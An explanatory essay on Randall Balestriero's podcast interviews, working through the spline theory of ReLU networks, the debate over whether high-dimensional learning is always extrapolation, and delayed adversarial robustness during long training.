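# Randall Balestriero on Machine Learning Street Talk: what deep networks compute and where language models fall short

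## The interviews and the spline description of neural networks

Randall Balestriero is an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University. He works on the theory of deep networks, the many-layered models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, especially the geometry of what they compute. Between 2022 and 2025 he appeared at least four times on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). Tim Scarfe runs the podcast, and Keith Duggar often joins him. The conversations cover whether networks extrapolate, why they sometimes become robust late in training, and whether a language model always needs its expensive first round of training.

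Balestriero came to neural networks from signal processing. According to the Simons Foundation's *Randall Balestriero, Ph.D*, he began in 2013 with learnable wavelets, which are short wave-like functions that pick out what a signal does at a particular place and scale. This work was used in NASA's detection of marsquakes. In 2016 he started a doctorate at Rice University with Richard Baraniuk and turned to the theory of deep networks. He joined Meta's AI lab in 2021 as a postdoc with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, then went to the investment firm Citadel in 2023 to work on noisy financial data before moving to Brown. He and LeCun still collaborate. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun unveils LeJEPA, likely his final Meta project* describes their joint method for self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data with a task built from the data itself.

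| Date | Episode | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | #61, with LeCun | Over 1 h 40 min | Interpolation and extrapolation |
| 11 December 2022 | #86, with LeCun, at the NeurIPS conference | 30 min | Self-supervised learning |
| 8 February 2025 | "Think Elastic Origami!" | 1 h 18 min | Spline geometry, late robustness, toxicity detection in language models |
| 23 April 2025 | "LLMs without pretraining and SSL" | 34 min | Language models trained from scratch, self-supervised learning, climate data |

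The four interviews differ in how much time they spend on splines. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list, the January 2022 episode spends sixteen minutes on "linearisation" in networks before either guest appears. Balestriero appears only in about the last twelve minutes of *#86* (2022), and mostly discusses a different paper. The February 2025 episode, *Want to Understand Neural Networks?* (2025), opens with spline theory and returns to it half an hour in. The word "spline" never comes up in the April conversation, *Prof. Randall Balestriero* (2025), but Balestriero describes using wavelets to model climate data with sharp local changes, and adds that he would rather let a model learn its own basis from the data. A ReLU network does something close to that, as the mathematics in the rest of this section shows.

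In the notes to its December 2022 episode, Machine Learning Street Talk announced a fifth interview with Balestriero, another full conversation that would come out soon in a show on spline theory. No such show appears in its episode list for March 2022 to January 2023 (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2022), and its list for October 2024 to November 2026 has only the two 2025 interviews. The show may have been released between February 2023 and September 2024. The February 2025 episode covers the promised subject, but it discusses papers from 2024, so it must have been recorded later. The hosts were certainly interested in the theory. Their episode notes from early 2022 list chapters on it in conversations with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and with Alexander Mattick, and the Mattick conversation includes Scarfe's own explanation of it.

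### One affine map per region

A simple deep network alternates between two steps. The first, an affine map, multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The second, the ReLU function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with a few dozen of these layers looks very hard to analyse.

For a given input, each ReLU in the network is either on (it lets its number through) or off (it outputs zero). Across inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, each ReLU just multiplies by one or zero, so the whole network is a chain of affine maps, which combine into a single affine map. With one hidden layer, the output is W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. This equals Ax + c, where A = W₂DW₁ and c = W₂Db₁ + b₂. Further layers add more matrices to the product, but the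 map is still affine.

A part of the input space on which the network acts as one fixed affine map is a linear region. Together the regions tile the whole input space, and this tiling is the network's partition. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, write the entire network as

f(x) = Σ_ω (A_ω x + c_ω) · 1[x ∈ ω]

where ω runs over the regions and the indicator 1[x ∈ ω] equals 1 when x lies in region ω and 0 otherwise. For any given input, one term of the sum survives. The pieces also meet without gaps, because affine maps and ReLUs are both continuous. A function made of affine pieces that join in this way is a spline, and the formula involves no approximation at all.

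A first-layer neuron computes ReLU(w·x + b) and switches at the boundary where w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a straight line when there are two inputs and, more generally, a hyperplane when there are D inputs, meaning a flat surface of D − 1 dimensions perpendicular to w. Twenty neurons with two inputs produce twenty lines, which cut the plane into at most 211 pieces.

### Folding

Second-layer neurons also form flat boundaries, but in the space of the first layer's outputs. In the original input space, these boundaries bend wherever they cross a first-layer boundary, because the affine map changes there.

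The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) shows this in one dimension with two neurons. Below 0, both neurons are off and f = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and f = x. Above 1, both are on and f = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The function therefore has three pieces, with boundaries at 0 and 1.

A second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(f − 0.5) has a single threshold, f = 0.5. But f passes 0.5 twice, on the way up at x = 0.5 and on the way down at x = 1.5, so the neuron's output bends at both points. The output is zero up to x = 0.5, rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 1, then falls back to zero at x = 1.5 and stays there.

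The input line is like a strip of paper. The first layer folds it at x = 1, which puts the point 0.5 on top of the point 1.5, and the second layer makes one mark through both sheets, so the unfolded strip has two marks. This folding is the "origami" in the title of the February 2025 episode. "Elastic" fits because the weights also stretch the paper. Changing the −2 in f to −3 makes the far side fall twice as steeply, as 3 − 2x, which moves the second mark from 1.5 to 1.25. The analogy fails to the left of 0, where the network maps half the line to a single point, because folding and stretching paper can't do that.

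Folding also gives depth its power. Between 0 and 2, f goes up once and down once. When its output passes through another pair of neurons, h(y) = 2 ReLU(y) − 4 ReLU(y − 0.5), the result goes up and down twice. Each further copy of h doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers of two neurons each make 1,024 pieces on that interval, while a single layer of twenty neurons can make at most 21. A function that zigzags hundreds of times is rarely useful, though, and counting pieces shows what a deep network could represent, not whether it will do well on new data.

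Other researchers have used the same image. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, use it to explain how feed-forward networks make classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. *The Space Between* (2025) defines a measure of how much a network folds space along a path through its regions, and adds a penalty on low values of this measure to training.

### Max-affine splines and templates

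The formal result dates from Balestriero's doctorate. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, proved that a large class of networks is a composition of max-affine spline operators. In such an operator, each output coordinate is the largest of a fixed set of affine functions:

z_k = max over r of (a_{k,r} · x + b_{k,r})

A ReLU neuron is the larger of two affine functions, w·x + b and the constant 0. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, needs one affine function for each value in the pool. A convolution, the sliding filter used in image networks, needs only one because it is already affine. The largest of several affine functions always curves upwards like a bowl, so a single operator can't rise and then fall as f did above, but a composition of operators can.

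Balestriero and Baraniuk interpreted the rows of A_ω as templates. If the network classifies photographs, then within one region the row for the class "cat" has one entry per input pixel value, and the score for "cat" is the inner product of the photograph with that row, plus a constant. In this interpretation, the network resembles a matched filter, a classical device that compares a signal with a pattern, except that the network's pattern depends on the signal. They also proposed a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes to be orthogonal, and reported better classification and less overfitting. The longer version of the paper, *Mad Max* (2018), uses the partition to build a distance between images, on the idea that a network treats two inputs as similar when they fall in the same region.

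The template reading is correct, but I think it is easy to read too much into it. A classical matched filter starts with a known pattern and detects it by comparing the input with it. A deep network selects its template according to the input (in the worked example, 0.7 is matched with the template 1 and 1.3 with the template −1). Nearly all the computation goes into this selection, which is the part we wanted to understand, and the comparison itself is trivial. The template is also just the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which can be computed without any knowledge of splines.

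The theorem is exact for affine layers, convolutions, max-pooling and piecewise affine activations such as ReLU and the absolute value. A final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, does not prevent the analysis, because one can analyse the network up to that point and apply the softmax afterwards. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid have no sharp switch between on and off, so strictly speaking there are no regions, and *Mad Max* handles them only by approximation. This concession matters because affine pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, so an approximate spline description with no limit on the number of pieces would fit almost anything.

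Attention is harder to describe as a spline. In this step, a transformer, the architecture behind language models, combines information from different tokens in proportions set by a softmax. Those proportions depend on the input and multiply other quantities that also depend on it, so the output is generally not affine on any region, however small. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, but point out that transformers use the networks they study as building blocks. For a language model, then, the spline description is exact for at most some components, and only those that use activations like the ReLU.

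### Whether an exact description explains anything

Even for a network made entirely of affine layers and ReLUs, the theorem alone can't explain what training accomplished, because the formula holds for every setting of the weights. It holds for a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and for the same network with random weights.

A list of the regions would not explain the network either, because it would have so many entries that it would be about as hard to understand as the weights. Twenty hyperplanes in general position divide a space of twenty or more dimensions into 2²⁰ regions, a little over a million, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Such counts are upper limits, and real networks may stay far below them. But Balestriero and colleagues expect even modest networks to have an enormous number of regions, and they concede that the formulas for the affine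 maps and the angles of the folds become unwieldy beyond two layers.

The best reply is that nobody needs a list of the regions, because they are far from independent. One set of weights determines all of them. Crossing a single neuron's boundary flips one entry of D between 0 and 1, which changes the matrix A only by one column times one row. The maps on the two sides must also agree along the boundary. Balestriero and colleagues note that this coupling allows a much smaller class of functions than arbitrary choices of regions and maps would. They list the network's implicit bias, meaning which functions in that class training tends to find, as an open problem. This seems to me the right place to locate the difficulty, because the spline formula makes the question precise but doesn't answer it.

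In the meantime, researchers can measure and draw the partition. *SplineCam* (2023), by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues, introduced an exact method for doing so on a low-dimensional piece of the input space, usually a flat two-dimensional slice. The program finds where the neurons' boundaries cross the slice, stores the crossings as a graph, and searches the graph for the tiles they enclose. Much of the computation runs on graphics processors, so the program can handle large networks.

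Balestriero and colleagues show a slice through the input space of a five-layer convolutional network that distinguishes photographs of Egyptian cats from photographs of tabbies. The images have 64 × 64 pixels, so the input space has 4,096 dimensions, and the slice is the plane through three training images. Even this slice contains a very large number of tiles, which are packed more densely in some places than in others. The boundary between "Egyptian" and "tabby" is jagged in the slice. As in the smaller worked example, it is a single flat hyperplane in the final layer, and the earlier layers, here four of them, produce all the folds.

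The drawing is exact, but it shows only one chosen plane in a 4,096-dimensional space. Another plane might look different, and Balestriero and colleagues leave the efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices to future work. Still, the uneven density is an empirical finding, unlike the formula, because it could have turned out otherwise. The density can also change as the network learns, and Balestriero's later work on late robustness tracks it through training as "local complexity".

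Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have a related idea called the "polytope lens". A polytope is a flat-sided shape such as a linear region, and *Neural network polytopes (Colab notebook)* treats "polytope theory" and spline theory as two names for one thing, with interpretability as a potential application. The idea is attractive because a region reflects which neurons are on or off across the whole network, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The network applies the same affine map to any two inputs in the same region, so the difference between its outputs is a linear function of the difference between the inputs.

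That makes regions well-defined units, but it doesn't make them concepts. The boundary between two classes can pass through a region, so exactly the same neurons may be on for two inputs that get different labels. The photographs that a network correctly labels "tabby" may also each lie in a different region. Interpreting regions in terms of concepts therefore requires knowing which ones belong together, and the partition alone doesn't show this.

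## The January 2022 episode: does learning in high dimension always mean extrapolation?

Episode 61 covered a dispute over whether neural networks only interpolate. Critics of deep learning had long said they do, meaning that the networks fill the gaps between examples they have seen and fail beyond them. According to the Machine Learning Street Talk show notes, LeCun thinks this criticism is "specious" because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation. The episode lasts 3 hours 20 minutes. It opens with a 48-minute introduction, including 19 minutes on interpolation, followed by an interview of about 52 minutes with LeCun and a separate one with Balestriero. The hosts write in the notes that the discussion "completely changed" how they think about neural networks.

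### What the critics meant

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus divided generalization into interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond them. He argued that networks can interpolate when they have plenty of data and the test cases resemble it, but that they extrapolate unreliably. In his best-known illustration, from the late 1990s, a network learns to copy binary numbers from input to output, but it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0. When given 1111, it outputs 1110.

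François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, instead attributes generalization to interpolation along a manifold in the second edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2021). A manifold here is a curved, lower-dimensional surface on which natural data lie. He warns that interpolating along it differs from averaging the raw data, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes a later remark by Chollet that language models "work via memorization and interpolation."

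### The convex hull test

The reply to the critics came in a paper from Facebook AI Research, three months before the episode. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, gave the word a precise meaning. A new point x is a case of interpolation if it lies inside or on the boundary of the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N, which means that one can write it as

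x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

Any point outside the convex hull of the data counts as extrapolation. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. This definition depends only on where the data lie, not on whether a model fits them exactly, which many researchers also call interpolation.

Laura Ruis (2021), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains why dimension matters so much. If four training points sit at the corners of a unit square in the middle of a larger square with sides of length 3, a new point chosen uniformly from the larger square falls in their hull with probability 1/9. For a cube inside a cube, the probability is 1/27, and each further dimension divides it by three. In twenty dimensions, the chance is about one in 3.5 billion, even though the inner cube now has over a million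 corners, each with a training point.

Others had already made the point. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the same definition and concludes that generalization requires extrapolation for data of high intrinsic dimension, even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old. The paper's reason is that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary. In 1,000 dimensions, the outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds 99.996% of its volume. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) used the hull to judge whether a model would have to extrapolate, but warned that the test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than samples. The hull is then flat and has no volume, so a new point will almost never fall inside it.

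### Curves, digits and photographs

One objection to these calculations is that real images fill very little of pixel space. Most random settings of the pixels look like static, and the variation among real photographs may come from far fewer factors than there are pixels. If the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, new images might fall inside the hull after all.

Balestriero and colleagues tested this with three kinds of synthetic data, using 500,000 random trials for each estimate. The first was a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud of points that fills the whole space. According to Ruis, who reproduced the result, a new point in two dimensions has a roughly even chance of falling in the hull of 10 training points, but in seven dimensions it takes about 250 training points to give the same chance. The second kind of data lay on a one-dimensional curve that winds through the space, yet the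 number of training points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the space. Finally, they put a Gaussian cloud in a flat four-dimensional subspace and increased the dimension of the space around it, which did not change the number of training points needed. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data.

A circle shows why a low-dimensional manifold doesn't help. The straight segment between two points on a circle passes through the inside, so a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of any finite training set unless it matches a training point. But with 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, a new point is never more than about 0.000005 from the hull. Copying the label of the nearest training point would probably work very well here, even though every new point would still count as extrapolation.

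For real data, Balestriero and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They either kept a central patch of each image or smoothed and shrank the whole image, then counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training set. The share fell exponentially as they kept more dimensions, up to 147. That is less than 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet picture, but enlarging the patch further could only lower the share. If a full image is a weighted average of training images, each patch of it is an average of the matching training patches, with the same weights. So if a patch is outside the hull of the training patches, the full image is also outside the hull of the training images.

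One possible objection is that networks interpolate between learned features, not pixels. To test this, the researchers passed the images through ResNet18, a standard image network with 512 features in its final representation, and chose 10, 20 or 30 of those features at random. They did the same with an untrained ResNet18 and with a random linear projection. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull at 10, 20 and 30 dimensions.

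| Data set | Random projection | Untrained ResNet18 | ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

The pretrained features for ImageNet give the clearest result, a fall from 90% to 26% to 1%. With the same network, 14% of MNIST digits are still inside the hull at 30 dimensions, with a spread of plus or minus 12 points, so the result depends heavily on which features are chosen. Random projection leaves 22% of ImageNet inside. Comparing the rows is risky because the ImageNet training set had a million images and the other two had 50,000 each, and more points make a bigger hull. Still, the percentage inside falls steeply in every series, and the argument about patches also applies to features, because adding the remaining features can only push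 more images out.

The researchers also suggest why people find this surprising. They took the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods for visualising data. In the drawings, many corners looked as if they lay between others. People who picture data through such plots will tend to see interpolation where there is none.

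### The theorem behind the paper

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments and contains an error, although the error favours the paper's conclusion. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about N points chosen uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As the paper states it, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of those points tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it.

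The 1988 theorem, as restated in *A Note on Sylvester's Four-Point Problem* (Bárány, 2001), concerns a different event, convex position, in which none of the N points lies in the hull of the others. The probability of this tends to 1 when N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 when N is above d·2^(d/2). Below the lower threshold, a new point is indeed almost certain to be outside the hull. Above the upper one, the theorem implies only that at least one of the points probably lies inside the hull of the rest.

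The birthday problem involves the same distinction. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but a newcomer has only about a 6% chance of sharing one with anybody there.

For a new point in a ball of radius 1, a short argument gives a much stronger bound. Let y be any point in the hull, so that y = Σ λ_i x_i. Taking the inner product of both sides with y gives Σ λ_i (x_i · y) = |y|². The left-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers x_i · y, so at least one of them is at least |y|². For that i,

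|y − x_i/2|² = |y|² − x_i · y + |x_i|²/4 ≤ |x_i|²/4 ≤ 1/4

So y lies within 1/2 of the point x_i/2. This holds for every y in the hull, so N balls of radius 1/2 cover the hull. Each has 1/2^d of the volume of the unit ball, so the hull fills at most N/2^d of the unit ball. The probability of interpolation is therefore at most N/2^d.

With a million training points in 100 dimensions, the probability of interpolation is below 10⁶/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. According to the paper, interpolation in 100 dimensions should become the normal case above about 11 trillion points. At that threshold, the probability is still less than 10⁻¹⁷. Half of the theorem as printed is therefore false, but correcting it makes interpolation rarer than the theorem implies.

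Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) proved in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that for the hull to fill half the ball, N must grow roughly like d^(d/2), faster than any exponential. Their formula is for the limit of large d, but applying it at d = 100 gives more than 10⁹⁰ points.

The shape of the distribution matters a great deal, though. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a result for training points at random corners of a cube, where the hull begins to fill the cube once N passes about 1.213^d. At d = 100 this is around 240 million, a feasible size for a data set. This setup makes interpolation easier, because the training points sit at the corners while the new points come from all over the cube. But the result still means that no theorem supports the paper's claim about *every* data set with more than 100 dimensions, so the claim about images has to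 rest on the tests with images.

### How far outside the hull

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how far a point is from the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had measured the distances nine months before the LeCun paper. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull. This was also true in a ResNet's internal representation of CIFAR-10, even after the last pooling layer reduced it to 64 dimensions. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838 and the hull's diameter was 13,621.

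These distances are large enough that moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull visibly altered the object in it. But random points would have been much farther away, and Yousefzadeh concluded that classifying these images takes a moderate amount of extrapolation, within the scope of the training set. He distinguished this from extrapolation outside that scope, where networks can fail badly. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat.

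Even moderate extrapolation raises a problem, because many functions fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1 and the correct outputs are the same. The function x + c·x(x − 1) fits both points exactly for any c. Changing c from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.025 between the two points, but by 0.6 at x = 3. Yousefzadeh (2022) makes a general version of this argument with polynomials in *Over-parameterization*. He concludes that a model needs spare parameters to control its behaviour outside the hull, and that the training procedure then has to select a good solution. If nearly all test images are outside the hull, the implicit bias of training matters for accuracy on ordinary inputs, not only strange ones.

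The most direct reply to the LeCun paper is about the choice of coordinates. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, on the activity of the last hidden layer of image classifiers. The compressed space had few dimensions, and the better the classifier, the fewer it had. In this space, most test samples lay inside the training data's convex hull.

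This seems to contradict Yousefzadeh, who found no sign of such a space in the 64 ResNet features, but both results can be right. An autoencoder can bend its coordinates, which can change whether a point lies inside the hull. On the circle, a new point is always outside the hull in the plane, but its angle falls between those of two neighbours. Having few dimensions is also enough to make interpolation likely, since even random projections to 10 dimensions put over 80% of test images inside the hull. Closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, which is the more informative finding.

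### What this does to the critics' claim

The paper refutes a claim that neither Chollet nor Marcus had quite made. Chollet had explicitly distinguished interpolating on a manifold from averaging pixels, and Marcus was concerned with whether test cases resemble the training data. Ruis suspected this mismatch within weeks of the paper, and quoted David Hume on long controversies in which the two sides attach different ideas to the same terms. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses another definition, which considers the line through two training inputs and calls points between them interpolation and points beyond them extrapolation. Under that definition, the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether a model is extrapolating.

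The experiments show that almost all test images lie outside the hull. Good networks still classify most of them correctly, so being outside the hull can't be what makes an input hard. Balestriero and colleagues draw the same conclusion and ask for geometric definitions that fit generalization better. But their test images came from the same source as the training images, so high accuracy on them is no evidence that a network can cope with a shift in distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes such a shift, in which a model that has learned to associate cows with grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

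Marcus's odd numbers show that inputs can fall outside the hull for different reasons. All the training inputs end in 0, so their hull lies in the flat subspace where the last digit is 0, and every odd number lies outside that subspace. The weights attached to the last digit never receive a training signal because that input is always zero. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this kind of problem hyperpolation, which means estimating a function outside the subspace or manifold that contains the existing data. By contrast, a new point on the circle is outside the hull but still on the manifold. LeCun's sentence about high dimensions covers both cases, but only the odd numbers are evidence for Marcus's complaint.

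The older vocabulary is still in use. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) describes networks as very high-dimensional interpolation and holds that they have no knowledge outside the support of their data. It argues that the universal approximation theorem applies only on a bounded, closed set. Under the theorem, for any continuous function on such a set, some network can match it as closely as one likes. This argument gives the claim little support, because the set can be much larger than the hull (it could contain every possible image of a given size), and the theorem doesn't determine which network training will find, inside the hull or outside.

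The same paper makes a better point, that a network's output is often linear far from the data because no new affine region comes into play there. For ReLU networks this follows from the spline formula. There are finitely many regions, so a straight line that continues far enough enters a last one and never leaves it. The two-neuron function from the previous section continues as 2 − x forever. If the true function is a parabola or a wave, the network will eventually be badly wrong. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, however, so an image classifier never receives arbitrarily large inputs.

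Whether a model can extrapolate reliably over a limited distance depends on the function it has to learn. Standard guarantees add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, so they say little about large shifts. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, proved a guarantee without that penalty for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they extend to complex-valued inputs. In their setting, every variable lies between −1 and 1 in training, and the test inputs may come from anywhere in a larger box. If all sides of the box grow by the same factor ω, the main condition is

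((ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1) · ‖b‖₁ < ε

Here ε is a fixed limit, and ‖b‖₁ is the sum of one number per variable, each smaller when the function is smoother. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls with the number of training examples m, roughly as m^(1 − 1/p). With p = 1/2, the error falls roughly as 1/m, a box 10% larger requires 2.8 · ‖b‖₁ < ε, and a box twice as large requires 51 · ‖b‖₁ < ε. The smoothness needed therefore rises quickly with distance.

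Adcock and colleagues also ran experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both, more training data reduced the error outside the training distribution, though more slowly than inside it. Their theorem covers polynomials and networks with smooth tanh activations, but not a label that jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a boundary, because that label isn't a holomorphic function of the pixels.

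## The February 2025 episode: late robustness and the geometry of language models

A network can fail even on inputs very close to known data, such as an adversarial example that looks identical to an ordinary test image but gets the wrong label. Such examples are central to the February 2025 episode. According to the contents list of *Want to Understand Neural Networks?*, a chapter called "Deep Networks Always Grok" begins less than eight minutes in. That chapter and the next, on adversarial robustness, take up about eight and a half minutes in total. A later 22-minute block covers the safety of language models.

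Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen data long after a network has fitted its training data. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97, so that 96 + 5 gives 4. The network saw a fifth of the 9,409 possible sums and had learned all of those by step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed around 20% for thousands of steps, then passed 99% at step 33,000.

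Image classifiers usually show no such delay in test accuracy, which rises along with training accuracy. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) asked whether these networks might still grok on something other than the unmodified test images. They kept training long after test accuracy had levelled off and measured accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images throughout. That accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose, a pattern they named delayed robustness. Robustness normally takes training on adversarial examples, so getting it from longer training alone would be valuable.

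### Counting the boundaries near an image

They propose a geometric explanation. A ReLU network's output can bend only at the boundaries between its linear regions. Local complexity estimates how many of these boundaries pass close to a given input.

To measure it, the researchers usually pick 25 random directions at right angles to one another and move a distance r = 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 points around x. They run all 50 through the network and count the neurons, across all layers, that are on for some of the points and off for others, because the boundary of each such neuron must run between the points. This count is the local complexity at x.

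In the first layer, this test is exact for the shape that the 50 points span, because an affine function with the same sign at every corner has that sign everywhere inside. In later layers, folding can hide boundaries. For example, suppose a neuron that switches at f = 0.5 follows the earlier function f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1). With x = 1 and r = 0.6, the two test points are 0.4 and 1.6. Since f equals 0.4 at both, the last neuron appears to be off throughout, although it is on between 0.5 and 1.5. The test therefore counts one boundary between the points, but there are three. With r = 0.2, only one boundary is in range, and the count is correct.

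A small r therefore matters. Humayun and colleagues found that the neighbourhoods kept their shape fairly well up to r = 0.014. In a small MNIST network, the count followed the same trend as the exact number of regions computed by SplineCam. The count is still a rough proxy, since a CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions and the method samples 25.

### Where the boundaries go

During training, local complexity around the data falls, then rises until the network fits its training data, then falls again. The first fall depends on the starting weights and does not happen if they are very large. Humayun and colleagues call the second fall "region migration", and in their experiments it always began before the late gain in accuracy or robustness.

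In the MNIST experiments, the second fall also happens around random points, so the region boundaries must be gathering elsewhere. SplineCam drawings show them concentrated along the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another. In one network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

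The best-known experiment used ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The network began to resist adversarial examples after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy on them nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy. A four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to resist them at around 10,000 steps, which is about 2,000 passes through the training set at 200 images per step.

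In the third experiment, a small language model (a 12-layer GPT) learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Here the second fall started before test accuracy peaked and continued while robustness grew. The attack changed the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which a user can't do by typing text.

All these tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges each input value in the direction that increases the network's error. No value may end up more than ε from where it started. The researchers used ε from 0.03 to 0.20 and steps of 0.0156, with 100 steps for MNIST and 10 elsewhere. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 is about eight of the 255 brightness increments in an ordinary image file. Ten attack steps can change a value by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the limit at the two largest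 settings, 0.16 and 0.20.

Large regions might help with robustness, but low local complexity is not enough, because the slope also has to be small compared with the lead of the winning class. As long as the altered image x + δ stays in the same region as x, the output changes by exactly Aδ, which can still be large. For example, a purely linear classifier has no region boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere. But if it gives each of 3,072 pixel values a weight of 1 or −1, changing every value by 0.03 can move its score by 92.

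### How often is "always"?

The claim is hard to refute as the researchers frame it. A network that shows no delay on the test set might show one on some other set of inputs, and nobody can try them all. A testable version is that ordinary training eventually makes networks resist adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues varied the training to see what changes the timing.

| Change | Network and data | Delayed robustness |
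|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 | Small network, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 | Small network, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Small network, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Small network, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Small network, MNIST | Later |
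| Adding batch normalization | ResNet18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR10 | Absent or much later |

Batch normalization is the clearest exception. It subtracts from each neuron's input the average of that input over the current batch of data. The neuron's boundary then passes through the middle of the batch, which minimises the average squared distance to the data, although the network also learns an offset that can move the boundary away again. Batch normalization therefore pulls boundaries towards the data, the opposite of region migration. According to the paper's appendix, nearly all modern, high-performing networks use batch normalization, which weakens the "always" in its title.

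Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, delayed robustness on MNIST. In a convolutional network on CIFAR10, it could speed up or delay region migration, depending on the amount.

The paper's answer to the "why" in its title is region migration, but this describes what happens and itself needs explaining. Humayun and colleagues find it natural that a classifier concentrates its boundaries where the label changes. They concede they have no theory of why this happens so late.

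### Stronger attacks

PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. The attack follows the gradient of the error, so it may fail when the gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Long training makes it a real worry. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that a network trained without weight decay can become so confident that rounding wipes out part of its gradient. The softmax sums the exponentials of the class scores, and 32-bit arithmetic drops any term that is too small relative to the rest. With two classes, this happens once the correct class's score leads by 17. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct class stops contributing to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues studied training, but a PGD attack on the same loss would lose the same part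 of its gradient.

Humayun and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, and saw robustness rise there too. In November 2026, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues reported a much broader retest in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, using AutoAttack on several kinds of network. For images, this included an attack that searches at random and needs no gradient. Robustness still rose as local complexity fell, so gradient masking can't fully explain the rise. The same pattern appeared in transformers with layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization that works on one input at a time.

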